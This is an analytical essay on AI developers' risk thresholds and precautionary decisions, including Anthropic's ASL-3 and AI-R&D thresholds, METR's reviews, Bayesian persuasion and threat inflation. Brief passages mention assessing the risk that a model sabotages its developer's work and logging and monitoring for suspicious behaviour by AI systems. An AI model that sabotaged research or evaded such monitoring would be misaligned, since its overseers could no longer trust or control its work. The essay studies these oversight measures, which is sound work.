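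For a while, better tests can reduce uncertainty about what a model can do. Karnofsky suggests preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run within a year or so. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that succeeded might still be unable to help a real attacker, but there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and adopt costly safeguards. Anthropic's standard triggers action much earlier, when a model has passed the easier tests but nobody has yet run the hard ones.

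### The biology decisions of 2025

Anthropic applied its standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold. But because Opus 4 had more knowledge of such weapons than earlier models, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for them. It called the decision precautionary and provisional. It ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards, and on the same day it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, with its ordinary safeguards.

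The new safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic limited the filters to a narrow range of dangerous subjects, so most customers could use Opus 4 much as they would have without them. Anthropic applied everything its policy required for a confirmed danger, but this was still a modest response compared with withholding the model.

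OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It classified the system as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activated the corresponding safeguards. OpenAI defined High capability in biology as the ability to give novices meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this but was taking a precautionary approach.

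The consequences of a High rating had changed since OpenAI's first framework. Under the version Karnofsky described in 2024, the company could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower after safeguards were taken into account. By July 2025, OpenAI could release a High model as long as safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Its cautious classification of the system therefore meant adding some filtering and monitoring, but OpenAI could still release the product.

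Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined "critical capability levels", including the ability to help a non-expert with known biological threats, and let the company choose safeguards case by case. If a model set off the warning tests before safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause further release or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. In the framework's September 2025 version, an alert threshold flags a model that may reach a critical level before the next round of testing. If a model has reached a critical level, company officials must judge the case for its safety adequate before general release.

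A warning at Google DeepMind can lead to more investigation before safeguards, whereas Anthropic's 2025 rule required safeguards until an investigation gave reassuring results. Investigating first makes more sense when safeguards are expensive and a good test is quick. In biology, the filters were affordable and good tests took months, so requiring safeguards first made more sense.

### Evidence that shows neither safety nor danger

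Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had expected these thresholds to show clearly when a danger had arrived, so that it could tell governments and other companies. Instead, models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't enough to argue strongly that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

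This is the case in the bottom row of the table above, where the model passes a test that has become too easy. The developer is about as uncertain as it was before the test, and it begins with the same uncertainty about the next model. If a rule requires safeguards unless someone can rule out the danger, the safeguards will stay in place indefinitely, even though nobody has shown that they are needed.

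Anthropic found that doubt about whether its models were dangerous was enough to justify restricting them, but made what it called "a weak external case" for others to do the same. A company can choose how cautious to be with its own models, but when it asks a government to restrict its competitors, those competitors can demand evidence of danger. Anthropic had no conclusive evidence. It had hoped that thresholds would persuade people who disagreed about the risk, but acting on doubt doesn't produce the evidence needed to persuade them.

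Cost also mattered. Anthropic reported that it could implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable expense. It doubted that it could do the same for higher levels, and cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights. RAND judged that security able to withstand the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A developer can act on an uncertain risk as if it were certain when that requires only better filters, but this is much harder when it requires something the company can't do.

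### A threshold for the speed of AI research

Anthropic's most disputed threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development. The company added it in October 2024, reasoning that very fast progress could outpace its ability to test models and bring on the other dangers before anyone had prepared for them. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for AI that can automate the work of an entry-level researcher and one for AI that can dramatically accelerate progress.

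On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, much as its policy would have required if the model had reached that level. As with Opus 4, doubt was enough to prompt the response, and the burden of responding was manageable.

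Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which described the acceleration threshold as compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could refer either to how fast models improve or to how productive researchers are. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant how fast models improve.

The two readings imply very different thresholds. Making researchers twice as productive speeds up progress by much less than a factor of two, because better models come partly from more computing power, and new ideas need experiments as well as people. Using a simple model, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of progress takes a four- to ninefold increase in what researchers can do, and perhaps tenfold once the easiest discoveries are gone. If Anthropic had meant productivity,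 it would probably have crossed the threshold much earlier.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains the most detailed definition. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider it met if all of the following hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
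- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double the rate would increase it by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

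Anthropic's July changes included the comparison with past progress. Without AI, progress might slow to half its old rate as discoveries become harder. AI tools that merely kept progress at its old rate would then double the pace expected without AI. Anthropic decided that such a doubling should not count, because it gives little reason to expect further acceleration. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

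### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and METR has reviewed the parts about automated research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February report that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its conclusion on other evidence, including its own tests.

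The August report covered models that were closer to the threshold. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report that METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought it was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

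METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

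On the same day, METR published a broader assessment based on nearly three months of access to internal data and staff. Brinsa reports several estimates from it, and the table lists them with the August figure.

| Speed-up | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.97 times | Pace implied by one indicator in the private August report |
| 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Rise in a combined benchmark score after October 2025 |
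| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same rise under other assumptions about how difficult the tasks are |
| About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | Judgement of most of METR's team for October 2026 |
| About 12 times | Staff members' average estimate of how much AI speeds up their own work |

The uncertainty in these figures is much larger than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so no available measurement could show whether Anthropic was above or below 2. The figure could also be lower if recent progress were compared with the fastest sustained progress in the past, as the policy requires. METR compared it with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic.

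The other two conditions were easier to meet. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, and the policy requires only that a substantial contribution be plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

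Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster.

The August decision also depended on the standard of proof. Anthropic thought a doubling was plausible but not the most likely reading of its evidence. Under the standard it had applied to biological weapons in May 2025, being unable to rule out the doubling would have been enough. Under version 3.4 it had to "observe or expect" the doubling, so it could report that it had not reached the threshold. METR described the line as an early warning threshold, but waiting until the event is more likely than not loses much of the advance notice.

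### What followed from declaring the threshold met

In early November 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about its risks. It wrote in its amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it filed a second amendment to its S-1 registration statement with US regulators. In the new wording, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...", not on what it had observed from current models.

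The day before, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Anthropic therefore acted on a forecast, as an early warning is meant to allow, but three months after judging a doubling plausible.

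Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans several measures for this threshold:

- pursue ambitious research projects on security against the most capable attackers
- keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems
- assess systematically how its models behave and whether its own tests could miss bad behaviour
- make its internal testers better at defeating its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to try
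- publish risk reports on all of this, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert

Some of this work had begun long before. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, for example. Most of these measures appear in its safety roadmap, whose goals Anthropic describes as public targets, not hard commitments.

The policy's firmer duties apply to "highly capable" models, which are those Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. If a risk report covers such a model and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must obtain a full external review. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, so the declaration of 10 November did not clearly require such a review. Anthropic was still willing to arrange external reviews, as it did with METR.

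The declaration did not automatically delay any model either. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. A model that Anthropic only expects to build could meet the first part of either condition, but both also require strong evidence about other companies, which Anthropic acknowledges it will often lack.

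The policy does describe a much more demanding response to this threshold. A developer should be able to argue strongly that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe themselves, and that neither its own employees, including its chief executive, nor even the most powerful states could use or steal them to cause one. But Anthropic recommends this for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. The formal declaration in 2026 that the research threshold had been met therefore required much less than doubt about one model's biological weapons risk did in 2025, when all the safeguards had to be in place before release.

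### How far do these rules ignore probability?

The biology rule treats a doubtful capability as certain, but it doesn't treat catastrophe as certain. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has the capability in Karnofsky's example. If it does, and nobody adds safeguards, there is a 5% chance each year that someone makes a serious attempt with its help, and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds. The annual probability of catastrophe is then

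10% × 5% × 10% = 0.05%.

A developer that treats the capability as certain replaces the first figure with 100% and acts as though the annual probability were 0.5%, which is ten times higher but still far from certainty.

Whether treating the capability as certain changes the decision depends on the price of the precaution. A catastrophe that kills ten million people is a loss of $100 trillion by the valuation used earlier, so a probability of 0.05% a year means an expected loss of $50 billion a year. A precaution that removes a tenth of that expected loss is worth $5 billion a year. If the capability is certain, the same precaution is worth $50 billion a year. The $100 million safeguard is worth buying in both cases, and a delay that costs $1 trillion is too expensive in both. In this example, the developer needs to know how likely the capability is only if the precaution costs between $5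 billion and $50 billion a year.

The rules also distinguish between levels of danger. OpenAI's first framework rated capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. The company could not sell a model that still scored high after safeguards, or continue developing one that scored critical. Anthropic also used a series of safety levels. Each threshold changes the required response abruptly, but several together approximate a graded response. New evidence about a model changes the response only if it moves the model to another level, so it matters most when the model is near a threshold.

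Developers have specified the lower steps much better than the upper ones. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail in 2023 but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more. In 2026 it decided that a fixed list of controls for future models would be too rigid, and that developers should instead make a strong argument that the risk is low. To decide whether the argument is strong enough, someone has to judge how likely a catastrophe still is and how much of that risk to accept.

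## Can alarmists and deniers exploit a fixed threshold?

The people who supply evidence about a danger often want a particular decision. A campaigner may want to stop an AI project, and its developer may want to continue, whatever the evidence shows. If the decision depends only on whether a probability reaches a fixed threshold, either of them can get the decision they want by moving the estimate just above or just below it.

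### Choosing a test to get an answer

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how often someone who wants a particular decision can get it from a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows their aim. In the paper's example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and must report the results of any investigation honestly, but can choose which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order.

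Without an investigation, the judge acquits. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to a conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows these rates, so an incriminating result raises the chance of guilt to exactly 50%, and the judge convicts. The prosecutor wins 60% of the cases, although everyone knows that only 30% of the defendants are guilty.

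The same method works for any threshold *t* and any starting belief *m* below it. A rational person's belief after a test must on average equal their belief before it, because someone who expected the test to make them more worried should already be more worried. If the test leads to action with probability *a*, and the person's belief is at least *t* whenever they act, then *a* × *t* cannot be more than *m*, so the highest possible chance of action is *m*/*t*.

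Suppose a government will halt an AI project if the probability of catastrophe is at least 1%, and currently puts it at 0.1%. A campaigner who wants a halt can get one 10% of the time by using a test that flags every dangerous project and 9.9% of safe ones. Of every 100 halts obtained this way, 99 are false alarms. A perfect test would lead to a halt only 0.1% of the time. If the threshold were 0.2%, the campaigner could get a halt 50% of the time by using a test that flags more safe projects.

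Now suppose the government starts at 5%, so it will halt the project unless a test reassures it. The developer needs results that lower the government's belief to just under 1%, and wants them as often as possible. The best test for this purpose reassures the government about every safe project and about 19% of dangerous ones. The chance of a reassuring result is

(1 − *m*)/(1 − *t*) = 0.95/0.99 ≈ 96%.

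A perfect test would prevent a halt 95% of the time, since the project is probably safe. The developer gains only one more percentage point, but all the additional projects that go ahead are dangerous.

| Threshold | Campaigner gets a halt, starting from 0.1% | Developer prevents a halt, starting from 5% | Dangerous projects that the developer's test misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 95.1% | 2% |
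| 0.2% | 50% | 95.2% | 4% |
| 1% | 10% | 96.0% | 19% |
| 4% | 2.5% | 99.0% | 79% |
| 10% | 1% | 100% | 100% |

A campaigner benefits from a lower threshold and a developer from a higher one. With no threshold, the campaigner can demand action without any test, by describing a catastrophe so large that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify acting. Pascal's mugger uses the same argument when he promises an enormous reward for a wallet.

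How much harm this does depends on whether the threshold matches the break-even probability of the response. If it does, a government whose belief is exactly at the threshold expects to lose as much by acting as by not acting, so the campaigner's test neither helps nor harms it. The year's delay from the earlier example breaks even at 10%. A government that orders it at 1% pays $1 trillion for an expected benefit of $100 billion, so it expects to lose $900 billion on each delay the campaigner obtains.

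The same 1% threshold is far too high for the $100 million safeguard. A developer who gets the estimate down to just under 1% avoids buying a safeguard with an expected benefit of almost $100 billion. If every response has the same threshold, alarmists can easily obtain some responses and deniers can easily avoid others.

### When the sender can hide or invent results

The model assumes that the sender and the decision-maker start with the same belief, that the decision-maker knows how the test works, and that nobody else supplies evidence. Above all, it assumes that the sender must keep to the chosen test and report whatever it shows. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that this last assumption is realistic in some settings. US prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered its design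 before enrolling anyone.

In the model, the sender can also choose a test of any accuracy. The campaigner's best test proves a project safe whenever it doesn't raise the alarm, but no existing test can prove an AI system safe. If a reassuring result only lowers the government's belief from 0.1% to 0.05%, the campaigner's chance of a halt falls from 10% to about 5%. The developer's best test likewise needs to be able to prove danger. If an alarming result raises the government's belief only to 20%, the developer can prevent a halt 79% of the time instead of 96%.

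The scheme works because the sender must report honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast their model with one that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, in which the sender can make any claim without penalty, whatever they know. Economists call this cheap talk. A campaigner who wants a halt in any case would always claim that the project is dangerous, so a rational government would learn nothing from the claim and keep its belief at 0.1%. It would also learn nothing from a developer who always claimed that its project was safe. Cheap talk can convey some information when the two sides' interests partly overlap, but not when the sender wants the same decision whatever the truth is.

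Frechette (2017) describes a game between these extremes. The sender, here the campaigner, announces a plan for what to report, but may get a chance to change the report secretly after learning the truth. An alarm persuades the government only if no more than 9.9% of safe projects set it off. If the campaigner has more than a 9.9% chance of being able to change the report, this alone produces too many false alarms, and a rational government will ignore every alarm, including the true ones.

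These limits disappear if the audience is credulous. Suppose people believe, correctly, that a type of study flags 99% of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. A single alarming study raises their estimate of the probability that a project is dangerous from 0.1% to 9%. A campaigner who commissions 100 independent studies of a safe project has a 63% chance of getting at least one alarming result, and can publish it and hide the others. A rational audience would ask how many studies there were. People who don't ask can end up far above the threshold because of an honest study that the campaigner selected for its result.

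### How officials exaggerated the threat from Iraq

Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, argues that the US government's case for invading Iraq in 2003 depended on this kind of selection. He distinguishes threat inflation from ordinary caution by four signs, any of which is enough: claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case claims about a series of unrelated questions, a lower standard of evidence for alarming than for reassuring intelligence, and circular reasoning. Kaufmann finds all four in the case for war. Officials reasoned in a circle, for example, when they cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

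In September 2002, for example, officials said that Iraq was trying to import aluminium tubes that were only really suitable for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Kaufmann reports that government analysts had already concluded that the evidence did not support this claim. Iraq had ordered 120,000 tubes, far too many for enrichment but a plausible number for artillery. The tubes also had a coating that suited rockets but not centrifuges.

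The government did not have to commit to a test in advance. It controlled the intelligence agencies, so it could publicise the assessments that supported its case and withhold the others. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that hiding results doesn't help a sender if the audience knows which test the sender ran and can verify what the sender reports, because the audience will be suspicious of silence. But most Americans couldn't know which assessments existed.

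Officials also changed what the evidence had to show. The policy debate had previously been about containing Iraq's aggression towards its neighbours, and most experts thought containment was working. In 2002 officials began to describe Hussein as a madman who might attack the United States at any time. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that the United States "will not and cannot run that risk". If no risk is acceptable, even weak evidence is enough to justify a war.

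Scholars disagree about why the exaggeration succeeded. Kaufmann attributes it to the government's control of intelligence, the president's authority in foreign policy, the new description of the threat, the weakness of the press and opposition, and the fear that followed the September 11 attacks. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) argues that neither presidential power nor public fear explains it. In February 2004, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that fixing the system would be more useful than asking who had lied, since leading intelligence services had misjudged the threat and parliaments and the media had failed to question their judgment. These explanations call for different remedies, because punishing liars would do little about honest mistakes that nobody checked.

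### Fear that spreads by itself

Public alarm can also grow without anyone controlling the evidence. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) draw on the psychological finding that people judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. When some people express fear of a danger, others who know little about it take this as evidence that it is real, and still others say they agree because they don't want to seem callous. As more people talk about the danger, examples come to mind more easily and the fear becomes more convincing. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and they call those who try to start one availability entrepreneurs. These can be activists, officials, journalists or companies, and their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both.

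Their main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State. A chemical company put more than 21,000 tons of waste in it between 1942 and 1953, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the local school board for $1. The canal overflowed in 1976, and newspapers began reporting residents' fears about their health. In 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found low levels of contamination that it did not consider threatening. But Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised protests and drew national attention, and the state health commissioner declared an emergency.

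In 1980 someone leaked a study of Love Canal residents before the EPA's scientific reviewers had examined it. The study reported chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. Other scientists later discredited the study, and a panel appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects. By then the authorities had agreed to move 239 families, and President Carter had ordered the relocation of 700 more. Congress passed a law to clean up waste sites across the country and had allocated $13.6 billion to the work by 1994. According to Kuran and Sunstein, nobody has proved that the canal posed a significant risk to anyone.

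The limit of *m*/*t* doesn't hold in a cascade because people count the same evidence several times. If ten neighbours are worried because they all read the same article, an eleventh who treats their worries as ten separate pieces of evidence will be much too alarmed. Reassurance can spread in the same way when experts stay calm because other experts seem calm.

Kuran and Sunstein don't think governments should simply ignore public alarm. They acknowledge that campaigns to raise alarm often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Some dangers that look remote in official estimates are real, and nobody would re-examine them without a campaign.

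### Do AI developers profit from fear?

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when a company gets the government to regulate in its interest. Sacks still held this view in August 2026. He thinks Anthropic wants rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily follow them, which would shut out start-ups and freely available models (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

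Critics of big business make a similar charge. *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (Ahmadzai, 2026) argues that companies are creating a panic to attract regulation that protects the powerful instead of the public. *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (Ringer, 2026) accuses them of trying to escape responsibility for tools they created.

The evidence for these charges is mostly about motives. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) notes that both companies issued dramatic warnings in September 2026, when they were preparing to sell shares and wanted to look like cautious market leaders. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as the military use of AI. Such motives are a reason to check the warnings but don't show that they are false.

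Amodei replied to Sacks in October 2025 by pointing to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. In August 2026 Amodei added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down leading companies and help smaller ones. He also said that good rules would leave room for open models (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic used this law to crush start-ups. It is weaker evidence about competition among the largest companies, where the law costs least for those that already do what it requires.

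Alexander (2026) gives the fullest reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most academics with no company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Several people have left AI companies to warn about the danger, some at great financial cost. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, years before Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology.

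This shows convincingly that AI companies did not invent the fear for profit. A warning that costs the speaker $2 million is also evidence that the speaker is sincere. But sincere people can still favour regulations that suit them, and Alexander's evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic's proposals are good for anyone else.

The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 is better evidence on this question. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic promised to revise it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company had shared the draft with a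 few congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill means asking for what is in it.

The draft is evidence against Sacks's version of the charge, under which we would expect very strict rules. It fits Ringer's version better, since a company might warn of catastrophe and then ask for rules it could easily tolerate. Kaufmann's first sign of threat inflation, a claim that disinterested experts would find implausible, is missing here because Amodei's estimate of the danger, though higher than the typical AI researcher's, is well within the range of researchers' answers.

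Even if developers don't profit from frightening people, officials who believe they do have reason to dismiss every warning from a developer. A developer with real evidence of danger would then need to prove it to someone those officials trust. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX".

### Pressure to find nothing

When a threshold applies to a developer's own models, the developer usually has more to gain from denying the danger. Karnofsky (2026), who had worked full-time at Anthropic on its if-then commitments since January 2025, describes this incentive in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy at the time would have required Anthropic to unilaterally pause or slow its work if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds. Karnofsky thought this could be "extremely damaging to the company" and bring little public benefit.

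As a result, he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities and that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He said, "I don't think we have actually made unreasonable calls," but he wished the company were not in that position.

The testimony that there was pressure is more reliable than the assurance that the pressure had no effect. Admitting to it was embarrassing for Anthropic, although it also supported Karnofsky's argument for replacing the policy. Anthropic had an interest in denying that the pressure had changed any decision, and people who yield to pressure don't always notice. No outsider has shown that pressure led Anthropic to make an unreasonable call. METR's later figure of 1.97 for the speed-up in AI progress was so close to the threshold of 2 that honest people could have decided either way.

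A developer can stay below a threshold without falsifying a result by giving a model too little time on a test, prompting it badly or choosing a favorable interpretation of an ambiguous result. Each choice may be defensible, and staff may make it in good faith. Karnofsky warns that people who find a requirement unreasonable will often follow its letter instead of its spirit.

The pressure grows with the consequences of crossing the threshold. The biological safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were manageable, but crossing a higher threshold would have meant a pause, which Karnofsky estimates could have lasted years. He thinks honest risk reports will be easier to write now that an alarming conclusion no longer has such drastic consequences. This is plausible, but the pressure falls partly because the report matters less.

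### Making the threshold harder to exploit

Outside evaluators can take the choice of test away from people who want a particular result. OpenAI has called for independent auditors to check the laboratories' progress if the government won't regulate them. An evaluator can also run a second test after an interested party has run the first. Suppose the government starts with a 0.1% probability that a project is dangerous, halts the project if that probability reaches 1%, and always waits for an evaluator whose test is right 99% of the time for both safe and dangerous projects. Even a campaigner who plans around the second test can get a halt only about 1.2% of the time, instead of 10%.

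If the evaluator's test is right only 90% of the time, the campaigner still succeeds about 9% of the time. The campaigner only needs to raise the government's belief slightly above 0.1%, because a false alarm from the evaluator will then push it past 1%. A low threshold therefore requires very accurate evaluators, and many tests of AI models are far from accurate enough.

Evaluators' access and accuracy are no use if decision-makers ignore their findings. International inspectors worked in Iraq for four months before the invasion, with almost no obstruction. By 7 March 2003 they had visited 141 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but the United States invaded later that month. Evaluators can prevent this kind of exploitation only if the rule requires their findings before the full response begins, or before a developer may release a model.

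Fixing tests in advance prevents people from choosing among results afterwards, so it would stop the campaigner from publishing the one alarming study out of 100, provided that the register lists all of them. But in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender fixes the test in advance and still gets the halt 10% of the time. Registration makes an interested party's evidence more believable without improving the test, so someone without a stake in the result should design the test or at least approve it. Tests also need updating when they become too easy, and whoever updates them gets a new chance to favour one side.

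Large enough penalties for false reports can make otherwise unreliable claims usable as evidence. A developer that would lose $1 billion from a delay, and has a one in ten chance of being caught lying, will be deterred only by a penalty above $10 billion. But these penalties don't apply to people who mislead without lying. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender influences a decision without lying, and an official told a reporter that the government's case on Iraq's weapons had been "just a matter of emphasis". A duty to disclose unfavourable results, like the one US prosecutors have, addresses more of the problem than a ban on false statements.

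Penalties can also silence honest people. Kuran and Sunstein discuss laws against false claims about products, such as the one beef producers used to sue the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey. If a law punished every warning that did not come true, someone who saw a 2% chance of disaster would keep quiet, because the disaster would probably not happen. The law should punish only people who misreport what they know.

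Kuran and Sunstein also recommend scientific peer review, cost-benefit analysis, a public database of risks and better protection of civil servants from popular pressure. These measures would make cascades less likely to decide policy. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that disputes about risk are partly disputes about cultural values, which expert analysis leaves out. They want procedures that are rational and respect different world views. Their objection applies more strongly to how much risk to accept than to whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

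Replacing one threshold with several smaller steps reduces what anyone can gain by pushing the government's belief across it. Suppose the full response costs $100 million and the government initially puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%. With a single threshold at 1%, the campaigner can raise average spending to $10 million. If the government instead spends $1 million at 1%, $10 million at 10% and $100 million only when it is certain, the campaigner can raise average spending to only $100,000, whichever step they design the test to reach. Kamenica and Gentzkow note more generally that the gain from persuasion can become very small as the number of possible actions grows.

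The steps don't have to be proportional to the probability. In the earlier example of precautions that come in degrees, the best spending was $461 at a probability of 1% and $921 at certainty. Someone who wants more spending cannot gain from any test, because $461 is already half of the maximum and a reassuring result would lower it. A denier who wants less spending has a selfish reason to find out the truth and should pay for a nearly perfect test, which would lower average spending to about $9.

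With smaller steps, a developer also loses less by admitting that a model is dangerous, which reduces the pressure that Karnofsky described. Smaller steps give people more thresholds to argue about, but each argument matters less. Some responses, such as stopping a release, can't be divided into steps. For those, the government or developer still needs a threshold close to the break-even probability and an evaluator with no stake in the answer.

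## Does acting regardless of the estimate remove the reason to improve it?

Independent tests cost money, and a test is worth paying for only if its result could change what somebody does. A test's value of information is how much it is expected to improve that person's decision.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 and has a 5% chance of happening unless a developer takes a precaution that costs 20 and is sure to prevent it. The break-even probability is 20/1,000, or 2%, so a developer who weighs costs against probabilities takes the precaution. The developer could first run a test that detects 80% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe cases.

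In 1,000 cases like this one, the danger is real in 50. The test raises the alarm in 40 of these and in 95 of the 950 safe cases, and finds nothing in the other 865. Ten of those 865 are dangerous, so a negative result lowers the probability from 5% to about 1.16%, and the developer drops the precaution. The developer therefore pays 20 in the 13.5% of cases with an alarm and suffers the catastrophe in the 1% of cases where the test misses a real danger. The expected cost is

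13.5% × 20 + 1% × 1,000 = 12.7.

Without the test it is 20, so the test is worth 7.3.

A developer bound by a one percent rule still takes the precaution when the estimate is 1.16%, so it pays 20 whatever the test result, and the same test is worth nothing. Fewer tests are useful to someone who plans for the worst case, because only one that ruled out the catastrophe altogether could change the plan.

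A test that can only cancel a precaution is never worth more than the precaution costs. In this example, even a perfect test would be worth only 19. Ignoring evidence therefore wastes little when the precaution is a cheap filter, but it could waste a great deal when the precaution is a year's delay that costs $1 trillion.

### Tests matter more near the line

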